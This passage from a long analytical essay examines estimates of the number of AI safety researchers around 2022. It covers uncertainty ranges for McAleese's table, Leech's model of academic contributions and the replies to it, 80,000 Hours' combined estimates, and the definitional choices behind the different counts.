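| Remaining 17 rows | | 241 | | 835 |
| Sum of squares | | 5,416 | | 9,485 |
| Square root | | 74 | | 97 |

The resulting range is about 205 (277 minus 74) to 375 (277 plus 97), well under half as wide as McAleese's. The "Other" row contributes 78% of the squared error on the low side and 52% on the high side, so better information about that row would narrow the range most.

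Treating the two sides separately is a shortcut, but it makes little difference to the result. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (2024) note in *Asymmetric Errors* that physicists have no consistent procedure for errors of unequal size, and that central intervals do not combine the way variances do. One of the curves they describe consists of two half bell curves of different widths, with half the probability on each side. Giving every row that shape produces a range of about 213 to 383, centred just below 300.

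Independence is a much bigger assumption. JCGM (2008), the international guide to measurement uncertainty, allows the root-sum-of-squares method only when the errors are unrelated. In its example, an engineer calibrates ten resistors against the same standard resistor, which could be off by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the standard is repeated in all ten.

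McAleese applies one definition of safety research to every organisation, so if it is too generous, it inflates every count. The lowest figures that readers gave for CHAI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute total between 15 and 20 people, compared with McAleese's 55. Counting everyone at CHAI, everyone Jacob Hilton put under alignment at OpenAI, and all 12 people McAleese found on the Future of Humanity Institute's website gives 82. Someone who is strict about one of these organisations will probably be strict about the other two.

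Other errors are unrelated to the definition. An out-of-date staff page at MIRI doesn't affect the accuracy of the estimate for Redwood. Some errors offset each other, as when McAleese puts someone in "Other" who belongs at CHAI. The errors as a whole are therefore partly correlated.

JCGM also gives a formula for the cases in between. It uses a correlation, which here would run from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that move in step. If every pair of rows has the same correlation r, the formula becomes:

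combined distance² = (1 − r) × (sum of squares) + r × (sum of distances)²

The downward distances sum to 178 and the upward distances sum to 281. With r = 0.2, the square of the combined downward distance is 0.8 × 5,416 + 0.2 × 178², or about 10,670, so the combined distance is about 103.

| Correlation between rows | Range for the technical total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 203–374 |
| 0.2 | 174–430 |
| 0.5 | 141–487 |
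| 1 | 99–558 |

McAleese's data don't determine the correlation, but a value between 0.2 and 0.5 seems reasonable given how much depends on the definition. Even at 0.2, the range includes the top of Levin's estimate of 100 to 200. All four ranges also assume that McAleese's bounds are accurate. Those bounds are his own judgements, so NIST would not call them confidence intervals in the strict statistical sense, and readers' corrections suggest that some of the original bounds were too narrow. None of the ranges accounts for organisations that he left out, such as Ought, which had 10 employees according to Larsen and Lifland.

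## Estimating relevant academic work from the top down

Neither McAleese nor Levin would have counted a university researcher who studies why image classifiers fail on noisy photographs and has never thought about human extinction. Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the July 2020 post that also contained his lists of names, that some of this research still helps with the risks from advanced AI. He reasoned that academia is so big that even a tiny useful fraction might match the entire output of the dedicated safety community. He had high confidence that the academic contribution was notable but low confidence in his particular numbers.

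### Counting work by its usefulness

Leech defined AI safety as anything that helps solve the problem of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. By this definition, someone can contribute to AI safety without knowing it. Most headcounts instead define the field by researchers' aims, as does the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Leech's definition is harder to apply, because researchers can report their aims, but nobody in 2020 could know whether a paper would later help control a system that didn't exist yet.

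Leech's argument relies on two overlaps. The first is between making AI more capable and making current systems safe. If a little noise reliably breaks a system, for example, fixing the fault makes the system both safer and more useful. The second is between the safety of current systems and the safety of AGI. For this overlap he needed only the weak claim that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning AGI, which he called the mid-term safety hypothesis.

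Leech's most obvious example was transparency, or giving people more direct access to what a system has learned and what its goals are. Transparency was a core mechanism in six of the 11 proposals for aligning AGI that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had recently summarised. Leech also listed older academic ideas that bear on alignment, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from their behaviour. And he pointed to Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the same topics as the dedicated community without mentioning AGI or alignment.

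A month later, the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) also described a second group of researchers. It distinguished the longtermist community working on "AI safety", which was concerned with AGI and its consequences, from a separate community of safety engineers who used the same term and had a long history of assuring real-world autonomous systems. Leech's model would include those engineers only if they were also academic computer scientists working on AI.

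### The formula

Leech began with a rough estimate that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then defined four shares:

- **C** is the share of AI work that is on capabilities.
- **S** is the share of AI work that is on short-term safety.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

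The safety-relevant share of academic AI, SR, is then:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities work that happens to help with short-term safety and, through it, long-term safety. The second covers work that is already about short-term safety. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives the size of the relevant academic field.

Leech used Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet that calculates with ranges, to enter his own guesses for the shares, and asked readers to substitute theirs before drawing conclusions. To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C = 80%, CS = 2%, S = 2% and SL = 5%.

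- Capabilities term: 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0008
- Short-term safety term: 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0010
- SR = 0.0018, or 0.18%
- 90,000 × 0.0018 = 162

That is about 160 people, in the middle of Levin's range for the entire dedicated field. Changing only SL to 20% raises the estimate to about 650.

SL has this effect because it multiplies both terms, so the formula can also be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S). With these inputs, the part in brackets is 3.6%, or 3,240 academics, and SL determines how many of them count.

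| SL | Relevant academics | After an 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 32 | 6 |
| 5% | 162 | 32 |
| 20% | 648 | 130 |
| 50% | 1,620 | 324 |

The size of academia matters much less. With SL at 5%, raising the number of academics from 84,000 to 103,000 only raises the estimate from 151 to 185. CS matters more, since raising it from 2% to 10% gives an estimate of 450. But even with exact figures for C, S and CS, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to several thousand without a figure for SL.

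Nobody has measured SL, and it isn't clear how anyone could. Leech acknowledged that it would be near zero if short-term and long-term safety were two separate classes of problem. It also depends on whether AGI resembles the systems that academics were already studying. The leading models still descend from the language models of the late 2010s, which makes an SL of zero harder to defend but doesn't help anyone choose between 5% and 20%.

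By using SL twice, Leech also implicitly assumed that capabilities work that happens to improve short-term safety is as likely to help in the long term as work by people who study safety deliberately. If the capabilities work is less likely to help, the first term is too large.

Several of Leech's choices lower the estimate. He left out the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute because he had already counted them in the dedicated community, which did perhaps a third of its work at universities. He also left out every other academic discipline and all of industry, which produced about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. These omissions make the model conservative only if SL isn't too high. 80,000 Hours later adapted the model and estimated 580 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

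### The 80% discount

Leech thought an hour of adjacent academic work was worth less than an hour spent directly on AGI. For the sake of argument, he assumed it was 80% less effective, so five hours of academic work would equal one hour of dedicated work. He mentioned academia's drawbacks, including paperwork, conformity and pressure to publish quickly. He ignored its advantages, which he thought included more senior researchers to train juniors, influence on policy and access to government-scale funding.

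With SL at 5%, the discount reduces 162 to about 32, meaning that the 162 academics together contribute as much as about 32 dedicated researchers. Adding the 32 to McAleese's 277 would mix a measure of contribution with a headcount, since McAleese didn't reduce anyone's weight for doing less useful work. An estimate of total contribution would have to weight the researchers at DeepMind and MIRI as well.

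Even the 162 isn't quite a headcount, because Leech defined the four shares as shares of work. It could mean 162 academics whose research is all relevant, or 1,620 academics, a tenth of whose research is relevant. If the academics also teach, it isn't an FTE figure either.

The discount may also overlap with SL. Leech used the overlap shares to account for most academics not trying to solve the AGI problem, and admitted that this might not be apt. A reader who chooses a low SL for that reason and then also applies a heavy discount for it is counting the same factor twice.

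### The replies

The post won $200 in a monthly prize for Effective Altruism Forum posts. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which ran the prize, praised the post's reasoning and multiple models, but the judge who wrote the announcement was unsure what to make of the tentative conclusions.

Buck Shlegeris put about 30% weight on Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the discount should be larger. In his view, alignment probably requires focused attention, and people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He suggested estimating the two contributions directly, and guessed that the dedicated community did roughly 70% of the work, weighted by value.

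Shlegeris took this to imply a discount much bigger than 80%, but the discount depends on how many academics there are. If 100 dedicated researchers produce 70% of the value and the academics in Leech's model produce the remaining 30%, the academics contribute as much as 43 dedicated researchers. The discount is then 74% if there are 162 academics, each worth about a quarter of a dedicated researcher, and 93% if there are 648. His inference therefore requires at least 214 relevant academics for every 100 dedicated researchers.

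The 70% guess is also consistent with Leech's claim that academia's contribution was at least on the same order as the dedicated community's, since a split of 70 to 30 is well within a factor of ten. The two men disagreed more about the value of the typical academic than about academia's total contribution.

Shlegeris also noticed a tension in Leech's evidence. Leech had found nine relevant academic contributions spread over two decades, but had then named two ideas from the dedicated community's output in 2019 alone that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech answered that he hadn't searched systematically, and that if even he could think of nine, there were probably many more. That is a fair point, but a longer list would not show that the missing contributions were as important as the two ideas from 2019.

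Leech conceded the main point. He said that he had used headcount because it was relatively easy, and that value weights were clearly better. He asked whether anyone knew of a review of contributions to alignment that could supply such weights. He also suggested that the disagreement came partly from different assumptions about how well general AI research skills transfer to alignment. He had tacitly assumed that they transfer fairly well.

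Other commenters tried to estimate how much less useful a researcher with the wrong aim is. One of them, Vojta, considered someone who works on a relevant topic without knowing that AI might pose an existential risk. He wrote that this person might be only 10% less useful, but that 98% wouldn't have surprised him much either. The 162 academics in the example would then be equivalent to 146 dedicated researchers at the lower discount, or 3 at the higher one. Vojta concluded that if the loss is large, there is a lot to gain from persuading academics to work on the problem for the right reasons.

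A commenter called Dan, who was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, had independently reached a conclusion like Leech's. He thought Leech had missed a lot of commercial work, because every company deploying these models struggles with robustness. But he also believed that more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions was irrelevant to existential safety, since it produced reassuring pictures and stories but revealed little about how the models worked. His figure is about the closest anyone in the thread came to estimating SL, and it implies a share below 10% in a subfield close to Leech's best example. Leech replied that he tended to ignore explainability research himself.

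### Is every field less neglected than it looks?

Another commenter accepted that AI safety is less neglected once adjacent academics count, but doubted that this mattered, because the same is true of almost any field. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on sentience or farming, but the commenter thought it would be weird to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Benjamin Todd similarly wrote that Leech's argument should lower AI safety's priority only if AI safety gets more help from neighbouring work than other problems do. He thought this was probably true compared with climate change, because spillover makes the most difference to fields that look very small.

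Todd also quoted the 80,000 Hours framework, which treats research on ageing in the same way. Few people work directly on preventing ageing, but most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort in its neglectedness score and allows for indirect effort under solvability. It reasons that adding dedicated people speeds up progress less when outsiders are already doing most of the useful work. Someone who uses that framework and also adds Leech's academics to the headcount would count them twice.

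Leech agreed that a uniform spillover would leave the ranking of problems unchanged. He still thought the absolute level was important, because people planning their work in AI safety need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. He had already written in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* that the field's priority probably shouldn't change, given how much more money and effort went into capabilities. The neglectedness scale supports this view, since adding the equivalent of 130 researchers (the discounted figure for an SL of 20%) to a field of 100 lowers the score by only about 0.7 points.

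The main critics accepted that some academic work helps, so a count of dedicated researchers leaves out some people doing useful work. The dedicated counts can still be right, since they were meant to cover people by purpose, and Leech's model adds almost nobody who meets that test. The thread produced no agreed value for SL or for the discount. Depending on those two values, academia's contribution could be negligible or larger than the dedicated community's. Leech later said of his own post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

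### Academia after 2020

Leech expected academia's share to grow. In his experience, junior academics were much more favourable to alignment than senior ones, and he thought ordinary academic incentives might eventually lead academia to far outpace the dedicated community. The commenter who had raised animal welfare agreed that outsiders would do more of the work in future, but thought it plausible that industry would get involved and academia never would.

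The later forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* was closer to Leech's view. It described faculty as at least starting to learn about existential safety with an open mind, and predicted that academic-style safety research would become less neglected.

By late 2025 there was evidence for both forecasts. In the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the Harvard interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia. But companies and well-funded nonprofits increasingly do the research, partly because universities can't afford to train frontier models. So far the commenter's guess about industry has held up better than Leech's hope that academia would dominate.

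David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". If so, few of the academics in Leech's starting population had AGI in mind in 2020, and anything they contributed was mostly unintentional. But Leech had several times met academics who cared about aligning AGI and had left no public evidence of it, so anyone compiling a list of names would have missed them.

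## How 80,000 Hours combined three estimates

In December 2022, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours combined McAleese's table and Leech's academic model with his own count. He estimated that about 400 people were working directly on existential risk from AI, three quarters of them on technical research. This replaced his August estimate of 300. Both estimates relied on AI Watch, Issa Rice's public database.

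### How names get into AI Watch

Rice says on the AI Watch site that there are no firm criteria for inclusion, only a rough procedure. People qualify by producing public work on AI safety that is new or that summarises the subject in an original way, and a couple of blog posts can be enough. Rice also looks for names that recur on Facebook and LessWrong, and for lists of workshop participants.

If an organisation states an interest in AI safety, Rice lists most of its staff. This includes office managers, who would not qualify if they did the same job elsewhere, but not funders. At organisations that work on global catastrophic risks in general, or that are trying to build AGI, Rice lists only the people who work on safety, or everyone if those people can't be identified. Two AI companies of the same size could therefore have very different numbers of entries, depending on how much each publishes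 about its teams.

Contributors type in the data by hand. The instructions for AI Watch tell them to look at team pages (often archived copies), LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook, and to write one line for each position. They also include some checks for common errors:

- One looks for different names with the same surname at one organisation, since these are often the same person, such as "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray".
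- Another finds positions that someone has entered twice.
- A third finds people who seem to hold two current jobs at one organisation, which often means that an end date is missing.

These checks would miss someone who appears as Alex at one organisation and Alexander at another, or someone who left their only job but has no end date recorded for it.

Rice acknowledges that many start and end dates are missing because they are hard to find. This is a serious problem for counting the field in a particular year, since someone who left in 2019 can look the same as someone who stayed. The database is also missing people, who Rice thinks are mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns. In November 2022 a commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reported finding no entries for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre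 for the Governance of AI. Wentworth was missing too. McAleese's table has 16 technical researchers at the first three organisations and 10 non-technical ones at the fourth.

The total depends heavily on who is counting the researchers in the database. Leech's raw count was 778. The same commenter asked about a statement that AI Watch had found 160 "notable researchers". The statement apparently came from an introduction to effective altruism that Benjamin Todd had linked to, and nobody in the thread explained the source of the figure.

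### The figure of 300

For *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (August 2022), Hilton went through the organisations in AI Watch and estimated what share of each one's listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk. He had to decide, for example, whether a research agenda was about AI safety in particular. For an organisation with 40 listed employees, raising the share from 25% to 50% would add 10 people to the total. The estimate took him three to four hours.

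About two-thirds of the estimated 300 people seemed to do technical work. His 90% interval ran from around 100, a third of the estimate, to around 1,500, five times the estimate, so he evidently thought the true number could be much higher.

Some readers found 300 surprisingly low, including one who had talked to "loads" of effective altruists who focused on AI. Hilton answered that his definition was strict and excluded the time he spent writing the article, as well as everyone else at 80,000 Hours. He also compared the number with the size of the effective altruism movement, which he put at up to 10,000 engaged people, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 of them focused on existential risk or the long-term future. He said that about 10% of "these people" worked full-time on existential risk from AI, but 300 is 3% of the larger group and 15% to 30% of the smaller one. The comparison suggests that 300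 is plausible, but it is too rough to rule out 150 or 600.

### The December revision

The new estimate appeared on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, but describes the field before the release. Its inputs were AI Watch's staff data for 2022, McAleese's table from that autumn and Leech's model from 2020. Hilton presented the change from 300 to 400 as an improved estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers, so it is not evidence of growth.

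This time he aimed to count full-time equivalents (FTEs). He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. He again left out trainees and people whose work might reduce the risk only indirectly. He then made three estimates, each with a 90% interval.

| Input | Technical FTEs | 90% interval | Governance and strategy FTEs | 90% interval |
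|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76–536 | 151 | 51–359 |
| Leech's method | 580 | 125–1,848 | 100 | 48–268 |
| McAleese's table | 267 | 110–552 | 81 | 36–193 |

To combine them he took the geometric mean, which for three numbers means multiplying them together and taking the cube root:

- Technical: 196 × 580 × 267 = 30,352,560, and the cube root is about 312.
- Governance and strategy: 151 × 100 × 81 = 1,223,100, and the cube root is about 107.
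- Total: 312 + 107 = 419, of which 74% is technical.

Rounded, that gives the published 400, with three quarters in technical research.

Most of the increase in the technical figure came from Leech's method. Without it, the geometric means of the other two inputs are 229 technical and 111 governance, or 340 in all, and the technical share returns to two-thirds. AI Watch did not cause the increase, because Hilton's second pass through the database gave 196 technical researchers, compared with 200 (two-thirds of the original 300). His governance figure rose from about 100 to 151.

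Leech's method also fits Hilton's definition least well of the three, because it counts relevant academic work whatever its purpose, while Hilton wanted to exclude indirect work. Hilton adjusted Leech's proportions to suit his definition, but he also added an allowance for relevant academic work outside computer science. The result was still more than twice McAleese's figure. The technical half of Leech's organisation count was only about 150 people, so academics probably make up most of the 580.

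The other two estimates have almost the same total, at 347 and 348 people, but technical researchers make up 56% of the AI Watch total and 77% of McAleese's. One possible reason is that Rice counted everyone at a general catastrophic-risk organisation when the safety staff were hard to identify, which would tend to include people who do policy or strategy. Hilton tried to correct for irrelevant staff, but he could only guess how many there were.

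### Why a geometric mean

The arithmetic mean of the three technical estimates is (196 + 580 + 267) ÷ 3, or about 348. The governance mean is about 111, so the total would have been 458.

The geometric mean suits quantities that people tend to misjudge by a factor. If one person guesses 100 and another guesses 400, the arithmetic mean is 250 and the geometric mean is 200. Measured against 200, both guesses are off by the same factor, since one is half of it and the other is twice it. This seems a fair way to combine Leech's model and Hilton's AI Watch count, because both produced headcounts by multiplying uncertain shares.

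The geometric mean also limits the effect of one very high estimate. If Leech's method had given 1,160 instead of 580, the arithmetic mean would have risen from 348 to 541, but the geometric mean only from 312 to 393. It does not limit the effect of a very low estimate. Halving the AI Watch figure to 98 would lower the geometric mean by 64 and the arithmetic mean by only 33. The commenter found many organisations missing from AI Watch, so there is a real possibility that its figure is too low.

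### Testing the interval

Hilton published a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000 for the total. He combined the separate intervals by assuming each estimate was approximately lognormal, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. On that assumption, the true number is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it.

To repeat the calculation for the technical estimates, we can divide the top of each interval by its bottom and take the square root, which gives the factor by which the interval extends on either side of its middle. We can then combine the natural logarithms of these factors in the same way as the distances in McAleese's table.

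| Input | Top ÷ bottom | Factor on either side | Logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 7.05 | 2.66 | 0.977 |
| Leech's method | 14.78 | 3.85 | 1.347 |
| McAleese's table | 5.02 | 2.24 | 0.807 |

If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel. The square root of 0.977² + 1.347² + 0.807² is 1.849, and dividing by three, because the result is an average of three estimates, gives 0.616. That corresponds to a factor of 1.85, so the range around 312 is roughly 170 to 580.

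If the errors are perfectly correlated, averaging the estimates doesn't cancel any of them. The average of the three logarithms is 1.044, which corresponds to a factor of 2.84 and a range of roughly 110 to 890.

The table below adds an intermediate case and does the same for governance. The last column adds the technical and governance limits, as if the two errors always went in the same direction.

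| Correlation between the inputs | Technical range | Range for the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170–580 | 230–760 |
| 0.5 | 130–730 | 180–960 |
| 1 | 110–890 | 150–1,150 |

Hilton's published interval of 200 to 1,000 is close to the middle row. Whatever method he used in his spreadsheet, a correlation of 0.5 would produce about the same interval, and that correlation seems sensible.

The three estimates are not independent. Hilton applied one definition to all of them, and changed some of McAleese's categories to fit it, so any error in the definition affects all three. The estimates also cover many of the same organisations and share some evidence. AI Watch's contributors and McAleese both relied on team pages, so an incomplete page would make both counts too low. Leech had also counted organisations, and *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* listed AI Watch's raw total among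 its evidence on the size of the dedicated community. The academic part of Leech's model is the only large component that the other two estimates lack, but it differs mainly because it measures something else.

Even the widest row in the table is based on averaging the three inputs, which makes sense if they all measure the same quantity. If instead one of the methods is right but we don't know which, we can give each a one-in-three chance and use the lognormal curve that fits its interval. This produces a 90% range of about 95 to 1,100 for technical researchers alone. The range is wider because it reflects the gap between 196 and 580, which doesn't affect the width of the averaged interval.

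The central estimate of 312 also has a small problem. Hilton called its three inputs (196, 580 and 267) means, but they are not quite in the middle of their intervals on a ratio scale. The middles are 202, 481 and 246, and their geometric mean is 288. Using 288 would lower both ends of each technical range by about 8%.

### Support staff

Hilton separately estimated that around 800 more people worked in complementary roles. He used AI Watch to find organisations with enough data, compared the number of researchers at each in 2022 with its total staff, and applied the average ratio to the field. The calculation gave 770 FTEs, with a 90% interval of 2 to 2,357.

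An interval that wide says almost nothing about the number, and simple arithmetic shows how it could arise. The number of support staff is the number of researchers multiplied by (1 ÷ research share − 1), where the research share is the proportion of staff who do research. With 419 researchers:

| Research share of staff | Implied support staff |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2 |
| 50% | 419 |
| 35% | 778 |
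| 15% | 2,374 |

Hilton's central figure implies that only about 35% of staff did research. Wiblin had put the share at around half in 2017, which would give about 420 support staff. Plausible differences in the share can change the estimate by hundreds, although this is a simplification because Hilton also allowed for uncertainty in the number of staff.

AI Watch is a poor source for this ratio. Rice deliberately adds office staff, while interns and former researchers are often missing, so the research share may look lower than it was. The method also misses people who help from outside the listed organisations. In August, Hilton's examples of complementary roles included journalism and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate).

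The 800 still matters when comparing totals, because adding it to the 400 gives about 1,200 people for 2022, three times the published headcount but with no more researchers.

### Why he stopped after two days

Hilton spent about two days on the revision and stopped there because he thought further work was unlikely to change the answer enough to affect anyone's decisions. The data had large errors that extra effort could not easily remove, and a longer study would still have depended on his judgement of who counted.

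He was right about decisions, judging by 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. Going from 300 to 400 people lowers the score by a quarter of a point, and his full interval, from 200 to 1,000, spans only 1.4 points.

His expectation that the mistakes would roughly cancel is harder to accept. Overestimating Redwood's staff and underestimating Conjecture's would cancel, but too narrow a definition lowers the count in every row. One reader argued that the definition discounted researchers whose work was technically indistinguishable from that of people "directly working on x-risks". If that reader was right, spending two more days on staff lists would not have corrected the undercount.

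### "A few thousand" people

In October 2025, *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025) announced a replacement for Hilton's article. The new article concentrates on AI systems that seek power, which the older one treated as its main concern but not its only one.

In the new profile, 80,000 Hours says it estimated about 300 people in 2022 and does not mention the revision to 400. It then cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100, which matches the total in McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. It suggests that this figure may be too low because the analysis covers only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. There is some support for this in McAleese's thread, where a reader listed organisations he had left out and he replied that he had never come across them in his search and would work on adding them.

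80,000 Hours gives no interval or breakdown for its estimate of "a few thousand". Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, repeats the estimate and says these people focus on the most important risks raised by AGI. Besides losing control of AI systems, those risks include people using AI to design biological weapons and a small group using it to seize and hold power. 80,000 Hours says that not all of the few thousand work specifically on power-seeking AI.

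So although the profile covers a narrower subject than Hilton's article, its headcount covers a wider one and also includes people at organisations that don't use the "AI safety" label. Rice looked for organisations with an explicit interest in AI safety, so Hilton's AI Watch count would have missed many such people in 2022. Including them would have raised the 2022 figure too, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

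For that reason, the two numbers in the profile are a poor measure of growth. Going from 300 to, say, 3,000 would be a tenfold increase. McAleese, who used a similar method both times, estimated 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is less than a threefold increase.

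## Who counts as a technical safety researcher

The four main counts for 2021 and 2022 use different rules for whom to include, and some of those rules are barely written down. Hogarth and Benaich explained theirs in a one-sentence note on a slide. Rice describes the procedure for AI Watch as a best guess. McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* begins with a short list of definitions. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), a forum post explaining the December 2022 revision, gives the fullest set of rules.

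| Decision | Hogarth and Benaich, 2021 | AI Watch | McAleese, 2022 | Hilton, December 2022 | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the work | Long-term alignment only | Explicit interest in AI safety, risk or alignment | Reducing existential risk | Directly reducing existential risk | AI Watch is looser |
| Engineers | No stated rule | In, at safety organisations | Research engineers in | In, unless they build general AI systems | Engineers who build models |
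| Students and trainees | No stated rule | No rule against them, but interns are often missing | In | Out if still "skilling up" | McAleese against Hilton |
| Part-time researchers | No stated rule | In, with no minimum hours | In, as fractions of an FTE | In, as fractions of an FTE | Whole people or fractions |
| Operations staff | No stated rule | In | Out | Mostly in a separate estimate | AI Watch against the rest |
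| Governance researchers | Out | In | Separate total | In the total, with a separate subtotal | Whether the headline figure includes them |

McAleese's 277 technical researchers make a convenient baseline for measuring these differences, because he published a figure for every organisation.

### Motive or content

All four counts depend on the purpose of the work, but none of the authors surveyed researchers about their reasons, so they had to infer purpose from papers, research agendas or an employer's mission. But people on a safety team don't necessarily share its mission. In *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, Jacob Hilton gave his impression that only a minority of the company's employees would name existential risk as their top reason for joining. He thought it mattered more to those who had joined for safety roles, but he did not suggest that it motivated all of them.

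ETO, a research-tracking project at CSET, judges papers by their content instead. Its definition covers research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. Work on robustness, explainability or bias qualifies regardless of its author's views on human extinction. CSET staff labelled articles by this definition, and ETO then trained a classifier on those labels.

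This definition is "broad by design", but it still leaves out some work that a narrow count would include. ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem or pose questions for later research are less likely to qualify. A good deal of the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum probably fits these descriptions. ETO also excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, although the Safety Conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, which is also broad, includes privacy.

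Counting researchers by the content of their work instead of its purpose would change the total more than any other decision. With the made-up shares in the earlier example of Leech's model, about 3,240 academics work on short-term safety or on capabilities research that overlaps with it. Including them all would raise McAleese's estimate from 277 to about 3,500.

McAleese may have used different criteria in his two counts. His 2022 table omits Stanford's Center for AI Safety, one of Leech's examples of relevant academic work, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists it with 20 FTEs and a founding date of 2018. If it already had 20 FTEs in 2022, including it would have raised that year's total to 297.

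### Engineers, students and part-timers

Hilton counted safety engineers, as McAleese did, but left out machine learning engineers who built systems mainly for other purposes, even if those systems might be useful for safety research. This exclusion matters most at a company like Anthropic, where safety researchers studied large models that engineers first had to build. Larsen and Lifland's figure of 35 technical staff there is 20 higher than McAleese's estimate, so counting every engineer would also bring the total to 297.

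When an AGI company's safety staff can't be identified, Rice's fallback is to list everyone at the company, which could, in an extreme case, add far more people. Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 145 researchers, around half the organisation, so this fallback would have added about 290 people for OpenAI alone.

Students affect McAleese's total more than engineers do. Without its graduate students and interns, CHAI would have only the eight researchers and fellows on its website, 17 fewer than he estimates. McAleese counts 31 people in the university groups at New York, Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. If each group has one professor and the rest are students, leaving out the students removes 26 people. If half of the 80 people in "Other" are also students or trainees, leaving them out removes another 40, and the total falls to 194.

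Excluding doctoral students is probably too strict, since they do much of the research in a university group. Hilton excluded people who were "skilling up rather than working directly on the problem", which leaves it unclear whether to count a student who is doing both. He also seems not to have applied this rule strictly to McAleese's table. He made what he called minor changes to its categories and got 267 technical FTEs, so most of the students and trainees were probably still included.

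The total also depends on how part-time work is counted. Jacob Hilton reported that, as of August 2022, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had recently begun spending half his time on safety. Sutskever would count as one in a headcount, 0.5 in an FTE total and zero in a count of full-time researchers. Leech guessed that there were 600 people and 350 FTEs in 2022. At that ratio, McAleese's 277 FTEs would be about 475 people.

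McAleese was not entirely consistent about how to count part-time safety work. In the 2022 comments, he proposed counting each part-time employee of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, as roughly half a person. In 2025, he said that his new count would exclude, for example, an "LLM researcher" who divides their time between testing models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods. Under his 2022 definition, the time that person spends on safety should count.

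### Operations and governance staff

Counting operations staff can change the figure for a small organisation a lot. The website of AI Impacts, a small research group, listed two researchers and two support staff, according to the comments under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. McAleese estimated 3 researchers, while a commenter thought there were exactly 5. The AI Watch procedure would give 4, since Rice includes office managers. For the whole field, 277 technical researchers would imply about 550 employees under Wiblin's 2017 rule of thumb that about half of staff do research.

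McAleese estimated that there were 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, or 363 in total, but it was not always clear which group an organisation belonged in. The 277 includes 10 researchers from GoodAI, which he first listed as non-technical but moved to the technical table after a reader pointed out that its research roadmap did not mention policy.

Not everyone at a policy institute works on safety. McAleese found a core group of about five researchers at CSET and another 20 to 30 people around them. Only about half of the more than 20 publications he counted from that year seemed to concern AI governance. His estimate of 10 falls between the core group and the full staff.

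Testing models for dangerous abilities is hard to classify. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a March 2023 forum post on the shortage of alignment researchers, thought the Alignment Research Center's testing work was closer to governance because it buys time without trying to solve the technical problem. McAleese counts such work as technical, and three testing organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) have 100 of the about 600 technical FTEs in his 2025 list. The choice hardly affected the 2022 total, which included only two people at the Alignment Research Center.

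### OpenAI as a worked case

Estimates for OpenAI vary widely, largely because the company did two kinds of alignment work. Jan Leike, co-head of its newest safety team, said in an interview (Filan 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*) that the 2022 alignment team had a "practical" half, which focused largely on GPT-4, and a "scalable" half, which worked on alignment problems that had not arisen yet.

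| Date | Figure | Who it probably includes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 7 | The main alignment team, without interpretability researchers |
| August 2022 | 30 | Practical and scalable alignment |
| August 2022 | 45 | The same 30 and 15 policy researchers |
| September 2022 | 20 | Authors of safety papers, adjusted by judgement |
| March 2023 | About 7 | Scalable alignment only |
| July 2023 | About 20 | The superalignment team |
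| July 2023 | More than 100 | People doing what had been practical alignment work |
| 2025 | 15 | Full-time technical safety teams |

Aschenbrenner's figure of about 7 for March 2023 covers only the scalable team. It matches the end-of-2020 figure only by coincidence, because that figure covers the whole main alignment team.

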